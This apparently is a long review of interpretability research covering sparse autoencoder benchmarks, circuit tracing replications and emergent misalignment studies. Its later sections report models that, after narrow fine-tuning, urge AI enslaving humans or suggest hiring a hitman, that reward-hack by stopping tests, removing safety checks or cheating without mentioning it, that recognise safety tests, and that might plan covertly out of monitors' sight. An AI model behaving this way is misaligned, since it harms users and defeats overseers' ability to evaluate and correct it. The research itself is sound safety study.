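| Method | Detecting a concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
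| Latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference in means is a very simple method. A researcher averages the activations for texts that contain a concept, subtracts the average for texts that don't, and uses the result as a direction. This method beat autoencoders on both tasks. Telling the model to include the concept worked far better than any method of altering its activations.

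Autoencoders did beat linear probes at steering, even though the probes were among the best detectors. A direction that distinguishes two kinds of text won't necessarily make a model produce them. Choosing latents with labelled examples made autoencoders much better at detection, but only as good as counting words, and it didn't improve steering.

Wu and colleagues thought inaccurate labels explained at least part of the poor result. The automatic labels tended to describe individual words instead of broader ideas. Steering with a mislabeled latent will fail even if its direction is useful for something else.

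Jørgensen and Hansen tested this possibility at the Technical University of Denmark in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026). They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They matched latents with tags by checking how often each latent fired on posts with a given tag, then kept the 50 best matches that passed some further checks. One check selected latents that seemed likely to influence the model's output, but leaving it out made little difference. With the chosen latents, steering scores on several sites were close to the LoRA score that Wu and colleagues had reported, but below the scores for prompting.

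Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledged that this was a partial rebuttal. It shows that at least some latents are much better for steering than their original labels suggested. But they chose the best 50 matches, so the test doesn't show whether someone with a particular concept in mind will find a good latent for it. They also compared their scores with the old LoRA figure instead of running LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, perhaps because the labels were simpler, and LoRA might have done so too. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a kind of "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful in research than in products.

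### How independent the tests were

Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, also found that linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than autoencoder probes did. With the MIT, Stanford and DeepMind studies, that makes at least four negative results, but the studies weren't fully independent. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both the DeepMind study and the MIT team's paper. The Stanford team thanked Nanda for advice on choosing latents.

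The DeepMind, MIT and Stanford teams also all used Gemma 2 models and Gemma Scope autoencoders, so a weakness peculiar to Gemma Scope could have affected all three. Such a weakness probably doesn't fully explain the results, because the MIT team repeated its main tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with TopK autoencoders from a different group. Google DeepMind's negative result is more convincing because it had built Gemma Scope, so its researchers had reason to hope that autoencoders would outperform simpler methods.

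Google DeepMind's release of Gemma Scope also meant that the MIT and Stanford teams did not have to train their own autoencoders, and it helped outsiders discover the tool's limits. Jørgensen and Hansen needed less than 24 hours on a single machine with high-end graphics processors for most of the sites they studied.

### Marks and Nanda on what the failure means

Google DeepMind's results led to a public exchange between Nanda and Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. Marks thought the experiment was useful but that Google DeepMind had drawn the wrong lesson from it. He argued that it had tested whether probes limited to a few concepts people understand generalise better than ordinary probes. They might not, he said, even if an autoencoder separated a model's activations perfectly into such concepts.

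Nanda replied that he hadn't changed his mind because of this experiment alone. Attempts to use autoencoders for other kinds of probing and for removing knowledge from models had also failed, and researchers kept finding new technical faults. The few successes seemed narrow or contrived. He would have been content if autoencoders had come close to linear probes, but the size of the gap suggested the autoencoders hadn't found the right concepts. If they were as good as people had hoped, he wrote, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases".

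Marks accepted much of this, but said a strong baseline can show two different things: that an earlier success was less impressive than it looked, or that people need interpretability less often than they thought. He did not count a linear probe as an interpretability method when researchers use it only to classify texts and never examine its direction. On that view, the better results from linear probes were bad news for interpretability in general rather than for autoencoders in particular.

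The two also had different uses in mind. Marks estimated that only about 35 percent of interpretability's expected value would come from discovering problems nobody had anticipated. He expected more to come from cases where researchers know what they want to detect or remove but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, they might want to distinguish a model that tells people what it represents as true from one that tells them only what it expects them to believe. If the people who label the data hold the same mistaken beliefs, both models will give the same answers on the training examples.

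Marks and his colleagues had shown how this might work with a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies. Gender and profession were correlated in the training data, so the classifier had learned to use gender. The researchers found and removed latents related to gender, without needing examples in which the two were uncorrelated. Somebody later showed that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks conceded that the task was easier than he had realised and became less confident that the method would work in harder cases. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise much in practice, since researchers willing to put so much effort into interpretability could create better data instead.

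Marks seems right about the single experiment, and Smith and colleagues had admitted similar doubts about what an ideal autoencoder would achieve. But Nanda was arguing about how his team should use its time, and that decision hardly depends on whether a tool fails because of flawed training or because it doesn't suit the job.

### Whether the field had invested too much

Google DeepMind's team speculated that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested in SAEs". It reasoned that such a large effort made sense mainly if autoencoders might transform the whole field, which now looked unlikely. The team extended this judgement to related tools such as transcoders, which it didn't expect to be a breakthrough any time soon.

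The team called its probing results disheartening but not enough by themselves to justify a change of direction. It did not promise to abandon autoencoders or say that others should, and it still thought them useful for investigating mysterious behaviour and finding faults in data. It acknowledged that it was hard to tell whether the autoencoders' own faults were permanent. Matryoshka autoencoders, which require a fairly small change to the training method, had already reduced some of them. The team wanted future work to focus more on these faults and less on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

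All three companies had worked on that trade-off in 2024, so the over-investment judgement applies most clearly to work they duplicated. In early 2024 nobody had run the comparisons that later made autoencoders look less promising, so the judgement doesn't imply that two of the companies should have stayed out. But any of the three could have trained a few linear probes on its own model with very little effort, and getting a result like Google DeepMind's a year earlier might have changed how much work they all put into improving designs.

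Nanda was blunter in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). He said that his team had spent most of 2024 on autoencoders and that he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of that year, when the team was trying to improve "pretty mediocre metrics". The team learned more once it asked what people could do with the method. He concluded that autoencoders are good for suggesting explanations nobody has thought of, but work less well than linear probes and simple steering when researchers already know which concept they want.

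### Different directions since 2025

By then, Google DeepMind had adopted what Nanda called pragmatic interpretability. His team now starts with a practical aim, such as preventing a model from recognising safety tests, and looks for a related task it can measure on current models. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they look for an objective task that shows whether they have learned anything true and useful. If they can't find one, they try another approach or problem.

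Nanda's favourite example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to behave perfectly in tests for misalignment, but it often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers calculated the difference between its activations on prompts about being in a test and on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference as the model ran. This seemed to suppress its recognition of the tests, so they could measure its behaviour again. The technique is close to the difference-in-means method that beat autoencoders in the Stanford comparison.

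OpenAI has tried to make the model itself easier to understand by training small language models in which most of the connection weights are zero, in the hope that people can follow the few connections that remain. It has also continued to use autoencoders to study misaligned models.

Anthropic kept working on sparse autoencoders while developing an alternative that describes activations in sentences. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) describes a method with two modified copies of a language model. The first writes an explanation of an activation, and the second uses only that explanation to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards explanations that lead to accurate reconstructions, so the text takes the place of a sparse autoencoder's latents.

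Anthropic tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motive. The motive caused dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An auditor with no access to the data that created the motive identified it in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the new method. Without the method, the auditor succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Anthropic's critic had asked for this kind of competitive test in 2024, although the success rate was still low and Anthropic had designed the task itself.

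The explanations can also be wrong. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that didn't contain it. Researchers can check a quotation against the text, but they can't check a claim about the model's reasoning that way. A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true explanation, just as it didn't guarantee a meaningful latent. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes in the explanations and tries to confirm them by other means. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation. Anthropic has released its code and trained versions for several open models, so other teams can at least look for faults without repeating all the training.

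In June 2026, Anthropic described how it was using sparse autoencoders in safety investigations. When researchers find a conversation in which a model behaves worryingly, they look at which latents were active and may then use them to monitor other conversations. This is difficult because even a short conversation can activate thousands of latents, many of which concern grammar or particular words.

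The turn-averaged version reduces the number by averaging the activations over a whole message before the autoencoder processes them. In one example, the open model Qwen 2.5 7B answered 95 when asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active ordinary latents concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the most active turn-averaged latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the turn-averaged latents as a complete description of a message 77 percent of the time. They were less useful for identifying which of ten messages they came from, with a success rate of 74 percent, compared with 95 percent for ordinary latents. Both results compare two kinds of autoencoder, so they don't show whether either would beat a simpler method.

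## Circuit tracing rebuilt outside Anthropic

A sparse autoencoder can show that a model has a latent for Texas, but not how the model uses it to reach an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues), published by Anthropic in March 2025, describes a method for following an answer back through the model. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method for ten investigations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. By August several other groups had rebuilt the method, some of which were working with Anthropic.

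### Transcoders and attribution graphs

In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. A transcoder is a sparse network that predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Unlike an autoencoder, which only reconstructs an activation, a transcoder replaces a step of the computation, so researchers can calculate how much one latent contributes to another.

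Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The prediction for the third layer, for example, is

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ list the strengths of the latents in the first three layers, and D₁₃ holds the directions that the first layer's latents write to the third. If a concept persists through ten layers, one latent can represent it, where ordinary per-layer transcoders might need ten. The drawback is size. For a model with 16 layers, per-layer transcoders need 16 sets of decoder directions and a cross-layer transcoder needs 136.

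The latents used JumpReLU, the learned thresholds that Google DeepMind had introduced in 2024. Ameisen and colleagues say the core logic of their graphs is essentially the same as in an earlier paper by Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda.

Anthropic's researchers replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer research model with their largest transcoder. The modified model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence. That is too inaccurate for studying a particular answer, so for each prompt the researchers add back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and fix the attention patterns at the values the original model computed. The corrected copy gives exactly the original model's output on that prompt, though it may compute that output in a different way.

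An attribution graph maps the corrected copy, with nodes for the input tokens, active latents, likely outputs and error corrections. The link from one latent to another equals the first latent's strength multiplied by the weight connecting them. If a "Texas" latent has a strength of 2 and connects to a "say Austin" latent with a weight of 1.5, it contributes 3. If a "capital" latent also contributes 2 and an error node contributes −1, the total input to "say Austin" is 4.

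Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Researchers remove the least influential nodes, which typically leaves a tenth of all nodes and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour explained. They then group similar latents by hand. To check the result, they strengthen or suppress latents in the real model and see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

### Who rebuilt it

The best-known reimplementation is Circuit Tracer, a free software library that Anthropic released in May 2025. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it in the company's fellowship programme. Their mentors were Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, who are listed first on the method paper, and all four wrote the library's paper, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). This was the least independent of the reimplementations, since it used Anthropic's algorithms under the supervision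 of the people who had devised them. But it applied them to new models, and according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), its first graphs for Gemma used transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope.

EleutherAI wrote a library called Attribute at about the same time. Its code was independent of Circuit Tracer's, but it followed Anthropic's design.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained its own cross-layer transcoder and wrote its own code for building and pruning graphs, using Anthropic's software only to display them. It followed Anthropic's method fairly closely, but it chose a test whose answer other researchers had already worked out with a different technique, so its replication could expose faults that the other two replications would probably miss.

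These groups may have had help beyond the published paper. Johnny Lin runs Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals that hosts Circuit Tracer. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) reports that Anthropic spent significant time helping other organisations implement the method properly. This help probably prevented many failed attempts, but it also makes the groups' success weaker evidence that someone could rebuild the method from the paper alone.

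### From Dallas to Austin

Anthropic's companion paper had traced how a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Its graph contained latents for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin, which suggested that the model worked out the state first. Hanna and colleagues found the same intermediate step in Gemma 2 2B, using a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million latents.

They then tried to change the state from Texas to California. They multiplied the Texas latents by −4 and raised the California latents, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original strength. The probability of Austin fell from 44 percent to 9 percent, and the model gave Sacramento 30 percent. They also reproduced a result about language. When they suppressed the latents for Spanish, the model continued a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan in English.

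This is good evidence that the method can find similar steps in another company's model. But the interventions were very strong, so they are better evidence that these latents can control the answer than of how much the model normally relies on them. The graph also contained direct shortcuts from Dallas to Austin. The test was not very demanding by Nosek and Errington's standard, because if Gemma had shown no Texas step, researchers could easily have blamed its small size.

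### "Greater than" in GPT-2

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes the harder test. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to predict a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien found neurons that jointly suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire studied the same model, so any disagreement between the two studies would have to come from their methods.

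Goodfire's transcoder found latents that promoted larger numbers, without the laborious experiments that Hanna and his co-authors had needed. But several of these latents were largely insensitive to the starting year. One promoted 62 even when the starting year was 90. Others worked only in a narrow range, and one activated only when the starting year was 11. Another influential latent promoted small numbers, which is wrong for this task. Yet another promoted even numbers after odd ones, and also activated before the last word of phrases such as "pros and cons".

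Goodfire concluded that its results confirmed the method could find interesting structure, but acknowledged that they were less clean than the earlier ones. Part of the difference may be that Goodfire chose its latents based on a single prompt, whereas Hanna and his co-authors combined results from many. Sparsity may also cause a transcoder to replace a general rule with special cases. Goodfire noticed that its narrow latents resembled those Anthropic had found for addition. This could mean that different models handle numbers in similar ways, or it could be an artifact of transcoders that both companies mistook for a property of the model.

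### The joint write-up of August 2025

In August 2025 researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research, the group behind Neuronpedia, published their results together in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI was not among the contributing organizations. The paper reports that the reimplementations reproduced many of the original findings. Anthropic's researchers helped write it, so it isn't an outside assessment, but it describes the method's faults frankly.

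Four teams divided up the work of testing eleven transcoder designs, partly to avoid duplicating effort, according to Lin. Their main measure was the replacement score, the share of influence on the answer that a graph traces to the input tokens rather than to errors.

Cross-layer transcoders generally scored higher than per-layer ones, though not dramatically, even with the same number of parameters. JumpReLU worked best in the cross-layer design but needed careful tuning, and TopK was a reasonable alternative. Adding a direct connection from a transcoder's input to its output reduced the reconstruction error on GPT-2 but generally worsened the replacement score, except when very few latents were active. Further training made the whole replacement model behave more like GPT-2 but lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705. Publishing both negative results was useful because another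 team could easily have spent weeks on either idea.

The write-up also describes a more basic problem. Earlier research had presented evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition did not recover the helix, and instead showed what Lindsey and colleagues call "lookup table features", each for certain combinations of numbers. Transcoders are trained to predict the right output, but not to preserve the geometry of the model's representations.

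All the reimplementations could share this error. Researchers noticed the discrepancy because somebody had studied addition with a different method.

Graphs are limited in two other ways. Each covers only one prompt, so it may show how a model adds 57 and 39 without revealing a general procedure for addition. Error nodes also have no incoming links, so researchers can't trace an influence back past one. Lindsey and colleagues found that in many cases a graph had too many error nodes for them to trace the important circuits.

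### The findings about Claude 3.5 Haiku

Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the original experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because its weights and activations are private. Other groups replicated the method and found some similar mechanisms in other models. Lindsey and colleagues admit that the mechanisms in small open models were often less "exciting".

When Anthropic's model Haiku had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic found that a latent for "rabbit" influenced both the final word and the words leading up to it, which suggested that the model had planned ahead, choosing the rhyme first and then writing the line to fit.

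Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same behaviour in the open Qwen3 models. They counted something as planning only if an internal representation of a future word caused the model to produce that word and also shaped the words before it. On simple tasks, they found both effects. For example, latents for "accountant" helped the 14-billion-parameter model choose "an" after "Someone who handles financial records is", and suppressing such latents made the model worse at this. With rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

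This doesn't refute the Haiku result. Qwen3 14B may be too small, its training may have been different, or its transcoders may have missed the relevant latents. Anthropic's transcoder may also have given a misleading picture of Haiku. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without access to Haiku. It would be useful to know because, as Hanna and Ameisen point out, unspoken planning could let a model scheme without alerting the people monitoring it. Ameisen works at Anthropic and Hanna did the research as an Anthropic fellow, so even this follow-up wasn't fully independent.

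Anthropic could reduce the uncertainty by training a second transcoder on Haiku with a new seed, or by asking another internal team to test the rabbit result without transcoders. Either would take less effort than arranging an outside check, though it wouldn't replace one.

### Extensions in 2026

The original method shows what information attention moves between tokens, but not why the model moves it. To help fill this gap, OpenMOSS, another research group, added sparse units for attention, and by April 2026 Neuronpedia could draw graphs that include them for Qwen3 1.7B. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) also reports that Circuit Tracer now accepts a set of TopK transcoders from Meta.

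Other researchers have extended the method beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma 3 4B, which accepts both images and text, but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to an image generator. In six comparisons, its transcoders were as accurate as sparse autoencoders with the same number of active latents, or slightly more accurate, so the ability to trace circuits does not seem to have reduced accuracy.

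Other approaches need no transcoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that a model's own MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder latents, and they trace circuits through the neurons directly. The circuits in OpenAI's models with mostly zero weights apply across inputs instead of to one prompt, according to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025). If either approach works on large models, much of the effort that several groups have put into training transcoders may have been unnecessary.

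### What the released tools saved

By August 2025 people had made more than 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia, where the method runs in a web browser and users don't need to write code or rent a processor. Hanna and Ameisen could study models of several sizes because Circuit Tracer's developers had already released transcoders for them. Outsiders have released more, including Jakob Hansen, who trained cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3 that work with Circuit Tracer. Anthropic benefited too, since Google DeepMind had already paid for the Gemma transcoders.

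Anthropic published advice on training cross-layer transcoders but not its training software, and other groups continued to duplicate each other's work on such software. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, list four existing open libraries for training these transcoders and add a fifth, with better support for large models and for analysing the results. They trained a transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight high-end graphics processors, using activations that took up about 20 terabytes before compression. They believed theirs was the first open-source software to do this for a model of that size. That claim is hard to reconcile with the joint write-up, which had reported results for cross-layer transcoders on the same model seven months earlier and described EleutherAI's training library.

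Some of these libraries serve different needs. EleutherAI's suits researchers with few processors because it computes activations as it goes instead of storing them. Writing separate code can also reveal mistakes. While writing its own training software, Google DeepMind found an error in the formula behind a standard function for selecting the largest values, though the error only made the function slightly slower and more accurate than requested. But five libraries are probably more than anyone needs for checking. Running two of them on the same model and comparing the results would protect against bugs better than having five that nobody had compared.

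## Emergent misalignment studied at several laboratories

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. A team outside the large companies reported it in February 2025, and by November OpenAI, Anthropic and researchers from Google DeepMind had all published work on it. Researchers studying it changed the model, the training data and the method of examining the model's internals. Their work is therefore a better test of what conceptual replication can achieve than the circuit tracing work, in which other groups applied Anthropic's method to different models.

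### The original experiment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the discovery and some later experiments. The researchers further trained (fine-tuned) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code in response to more than 80 percent of new requests. But it also wrote that AI should enslave humans, and advised a user who was fed up with their husband to consider hiring a hitman.

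On eight questions the team had selected, 20 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. An unmodified GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for agreement with human values. The researchers discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for values.

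The team also trained three kinds of control model. One learned from secure code, and another learned to comply with harmful requests. The third learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its training data had asked for it, for example for teaching. None became misaligned in the same way. The third control is the most informative, because only the apparent reason for writing the code differed. The researchers therefore suggested that a model learns the intention its training examples imply.

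The nine authors came from Truthful AI, the Center on Long-Term Risk, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities, and none listed any of the three companies as an affiliation. However, the team adapted its coding requests from Anthropic's earlier research on "sleeper agents", received comments from an audience at Anthropic and used computing credits from OpenAI.

### OpenAI looks inside GPT-4o

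In June 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They repeated the insecure-code experiment with newly generated code. They also had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and maths, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any of the fields caused broad misalignment, while training on correct ones did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

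The team also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and receives a score for each. The reasoning model o3-mini became misaligned when the scoring program rewarded wrong answers. It had no written examples to imitate, so copying the style of bad answers can't be the whole explanation.

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, OpenAI's researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents. They compared each latent's average activity before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 whose activity had increased most. They steered the model with each one and chose the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Adding these latents' directions to the original model's activations made it misaligned, and subtracting them from fine-tuned models' activations made those models behave better. The strongest latent fired on quotations from morally questionable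 characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" latent. The change in its activity perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones in the main set of experiments. It also became more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad and the model's answers still scored zero for misalignment.

Wang and colleagues called this a positive update on sparse autoencoders and said they had made faster progress with them than with simpler methods. This was useful counterevidence to Google DeepMind's disappointing results from three months earlier. It also fits Nanda's later view of autoencoders as a source of new explanations, since nobody had specified sarcastic or villainous characters in advance.

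### Simpler methods on open models

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* and *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* also appeared in June 2025. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo, and Google DeepMind's Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. The team wanted an example of the effect that anyone could study. According to Betley and colleagues, the team trained open models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Wang and colleagues report that a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time while remaining 99 percent coherent. The team could also produce the effect with a very small change to the model, a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix.

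For the second paper, the team used difference in means, which had beaten autoencoders in the Stanford comparison, to find a direction that separated misaligned answers from aligned ones. Adding this direction to a normal model's activations made the model misaligned, and removing the direction from several differently trained models made them better behaved. OpenAI's autoencoder described what had changed in more detail, but researchers who only wanted to control the behaviour did not need an autoencoder.

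Anthropic's *Persona Vectors*, published in mid-2025, also used directions in the activations, in this case to monitor and control character traits. Betley and colleagues report that adding or subtracting these vectors, either during training or in a finished model, changed the level of emergent misalignment. Owain Evans, who supervised the original study, co-authored *Persona Vectors*, so the two teams overlapped. In another paper, researchers including Rajamanoharan, Nanda and Anthropic's Sam Marks removed unwanted concepts from the activations during fine-tuning. This reduced misalignment roughly tenfold, according to Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, but researchers had to train an autoencoder for each model and interpret its latents by hand.

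### When models learn to cheat

Few developers would deliberately train a model on insecure code, but many models learn to cheat during reinforcement learning, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model rewarded for passing tests may make the testing program stop before it checks anything.

OpenAI tested whether reward hacking causes broad misalignment and mostly found that it didn't. A version of o3-mini that cheated on about 80 percent of programming tasks scored zero on the main misalignment test, as did a GPT-4o model trained on examples of cheating. But both were more likely to answer confidently when they lacked the tools to find the answer, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal.

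In November 2025 Anthropic reported a stronger result in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The company taught models about ways to cheat, either in the prompt or through invented documents such as news articles, and then trained them on coding tasks from its real training process. Models that learned to cheat also behaved badly in unrelated tests.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of AISI reran the study to find out whether the result held outside Anthropic. They used two sizes each of the open models Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, with open training software and the same three ways of cheating. They got the models to cheat quite reliably, but misalignment was uneven.

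In one of the most misaligned runs, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model had an overall score of 12.8 percent, which matches the average over six tests. More than four-fifths of that score came from one test, "Frame Colleague", on which the model behaved badly 65 percent of the time. On the questions from the original emergent misalignment study, the rate was 2.5 percent. For two of the four models, training on the invented documents raised the overall score before any reinforcement learning, an increase that Anthropic had not seen.

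The weaker result is hard to interpret because the two studies differed in several ways, any of which could explain the gap. AISI could not use Claude or Anthropic's training tasks, and its largest model had 120 billion parameters. It also corrected biases in Anthropic's tests and replaced grading rules that suited only Claude. The attempt still produced a new finding. Golechha and colleagues found that a common training penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from its starting point, led models to cheat without mentioning it in their written reasoning. They also released their code and trained models.

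### Replications and failures in 2026

Schreiber and Goldstein, two researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, ran the largest independent check. They pointed out that the original team had chosen its eight questions afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the misalignment rate was 6 percent instead of 20. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore wrote 240 new prompts, used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, and compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code.

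GPT-4o became misaligned again. Because the measure was new, this is stronger support than another positive result on the old questions would have been. However, only two of 12 open models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds, and three others did so with one seed. Larger models were generally more affected, but the correlation of 0.67 depends heavily on a few very large models and on an outside estimate of GPT-4o's size.

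Training on bad medical advice affected all 12 models. This fits what Turner and his co-authors found in small models, but it is also less surprising, since many of the test prompts concern harm and safety, and a model that has learned to be reckless about patients has to generalize less to answer them badly.

Schreiber and Goldstein also disagreed with the original team about whether stopping training early could prevent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had followed a 32-billion-parameter model through training and concluded that stopping early was unlikely to help, because misalignment and coding skill developed together for much of that time. Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of the seven affected runs they could stop before misalignment appeared and still keep at least 90 percent of what the model had learned about the task, but they could never do this with medical advice.

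In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect with risky financial advice on a 14-billion-parameter model, but found a fault in their first attempt to reverse it. About 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model and make it resistant to a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again. They also did not consistently find the sudden shift inside the adapter that Turner and his co-authors had linked to the start of misalignment. OpenAI had reported a similarly quick reversal with about 120 examples of secure code. Its model and data were different, so the new result does not refute OpenAI's, but someone should check whether answer length played a part there too.

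Some replications have also failed outright. *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, a blog post, reports that an open model the original team had also used answered with code after training instead of becoming misaligned. The replication used a different, more memory-efficient training method, so its failure is weak evidence against the original result.

| Study | Models | Narrow training | Broad misalignment |
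|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% on eight chosen questions |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, o3-mini | Insecure code, wrong advice | Yes, but not from cheating on code |
| Turner and others | Open models, 0.5 to 32 billion parameters | Bad medical, financial and sports advice | Up to 40% |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Cheating on coding tasks | Uneven |
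| Schreiber and Goldstein | GPT-4o and 12 open models | Insecure code | GPT-4o and, consistently, 2 of 12 |
| Rao and colleagues | Qwen2.5 14B | Risky financial advice | Yes, but sensitive to the data |

The basic finding that narrow training can cause broad misalignment held under these changes. The effect appeared in models from several developers and did not depend on the original team's choice of insecure code. However, the studies do not support any simple account of how common or severe it is. The negative results from smaller models were especially useful because researchers treated them as evidence about the claim, as Nosek and Errington recommend, and narrowed it to fit.

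### What the studies had in common

Most teams reused the original test. OpenAI used 44 of the original team's prompts but wrote a stricter grading rule, under which an answer that expressed a desire for more power counted as misaligned only if it was malicious or illegal. Rao and colleagues used the same eight questions and the same cut-offs. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also uses those cut-offs, with judge prompts it attributes to Turner and his co-authors. However, the judge prompts it prints are much shorter than the original team's and worded differently, so even rates that seem comparable may not be comparable.

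*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) argues that this habit makes results sensitive to a few questions, to the choice of judge and to the cut-offs. The team measured eight kinds of bad behaviour across eight open models and 13 training datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of bad behaviour could behave quite differently. OpenAI had noticed the same thing in 2025, when its code-trained models were more likely to talk about control or invading privacy, and its advice-trained models were more likely to give users harmful advice. Two teams that both report "emergent misalignment" may therefore have replicated only part of each other's result.

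The studies also shared a weakness in their training data, most of which a language model had written. When OpenAI trained GPT-4o on vulnerable code and poor answers written by people, it found less than 1 percent misalignment after excluding models that had become incoherent. Agreement among many studies that use synthetic data can't show how often ordinary human mistakes would cause the effect.

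### Whether the explanations agree

OpenAI's toxic persona latent, the misalignment direction from the open models and Anthropic's persona vectors sound like the same discovery. All three support the claim that researchers can increase or reduce broad misalignment by changing a model's activations along a single direction. The evidence for this claim is good because the groups found their directions in different ways.

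It doesn't follow that they found the same thing. Suppose that one direction, u, really causes the bad behaviour, and that researchers have found another, d, at an angle of 60 degrees to it. Pushing an activation a distance s along d also moves it along u by

s × cos 60° = s/2

If the researchers push twice as hard, they get the full effect, so successful steering doesn't show that they have the right direction. Removing d is a stricter test. If the activation contains an amount a of u and nothing else, removing everything that lies along d leaves

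a × (1 − cos² 60°) = 0.75a

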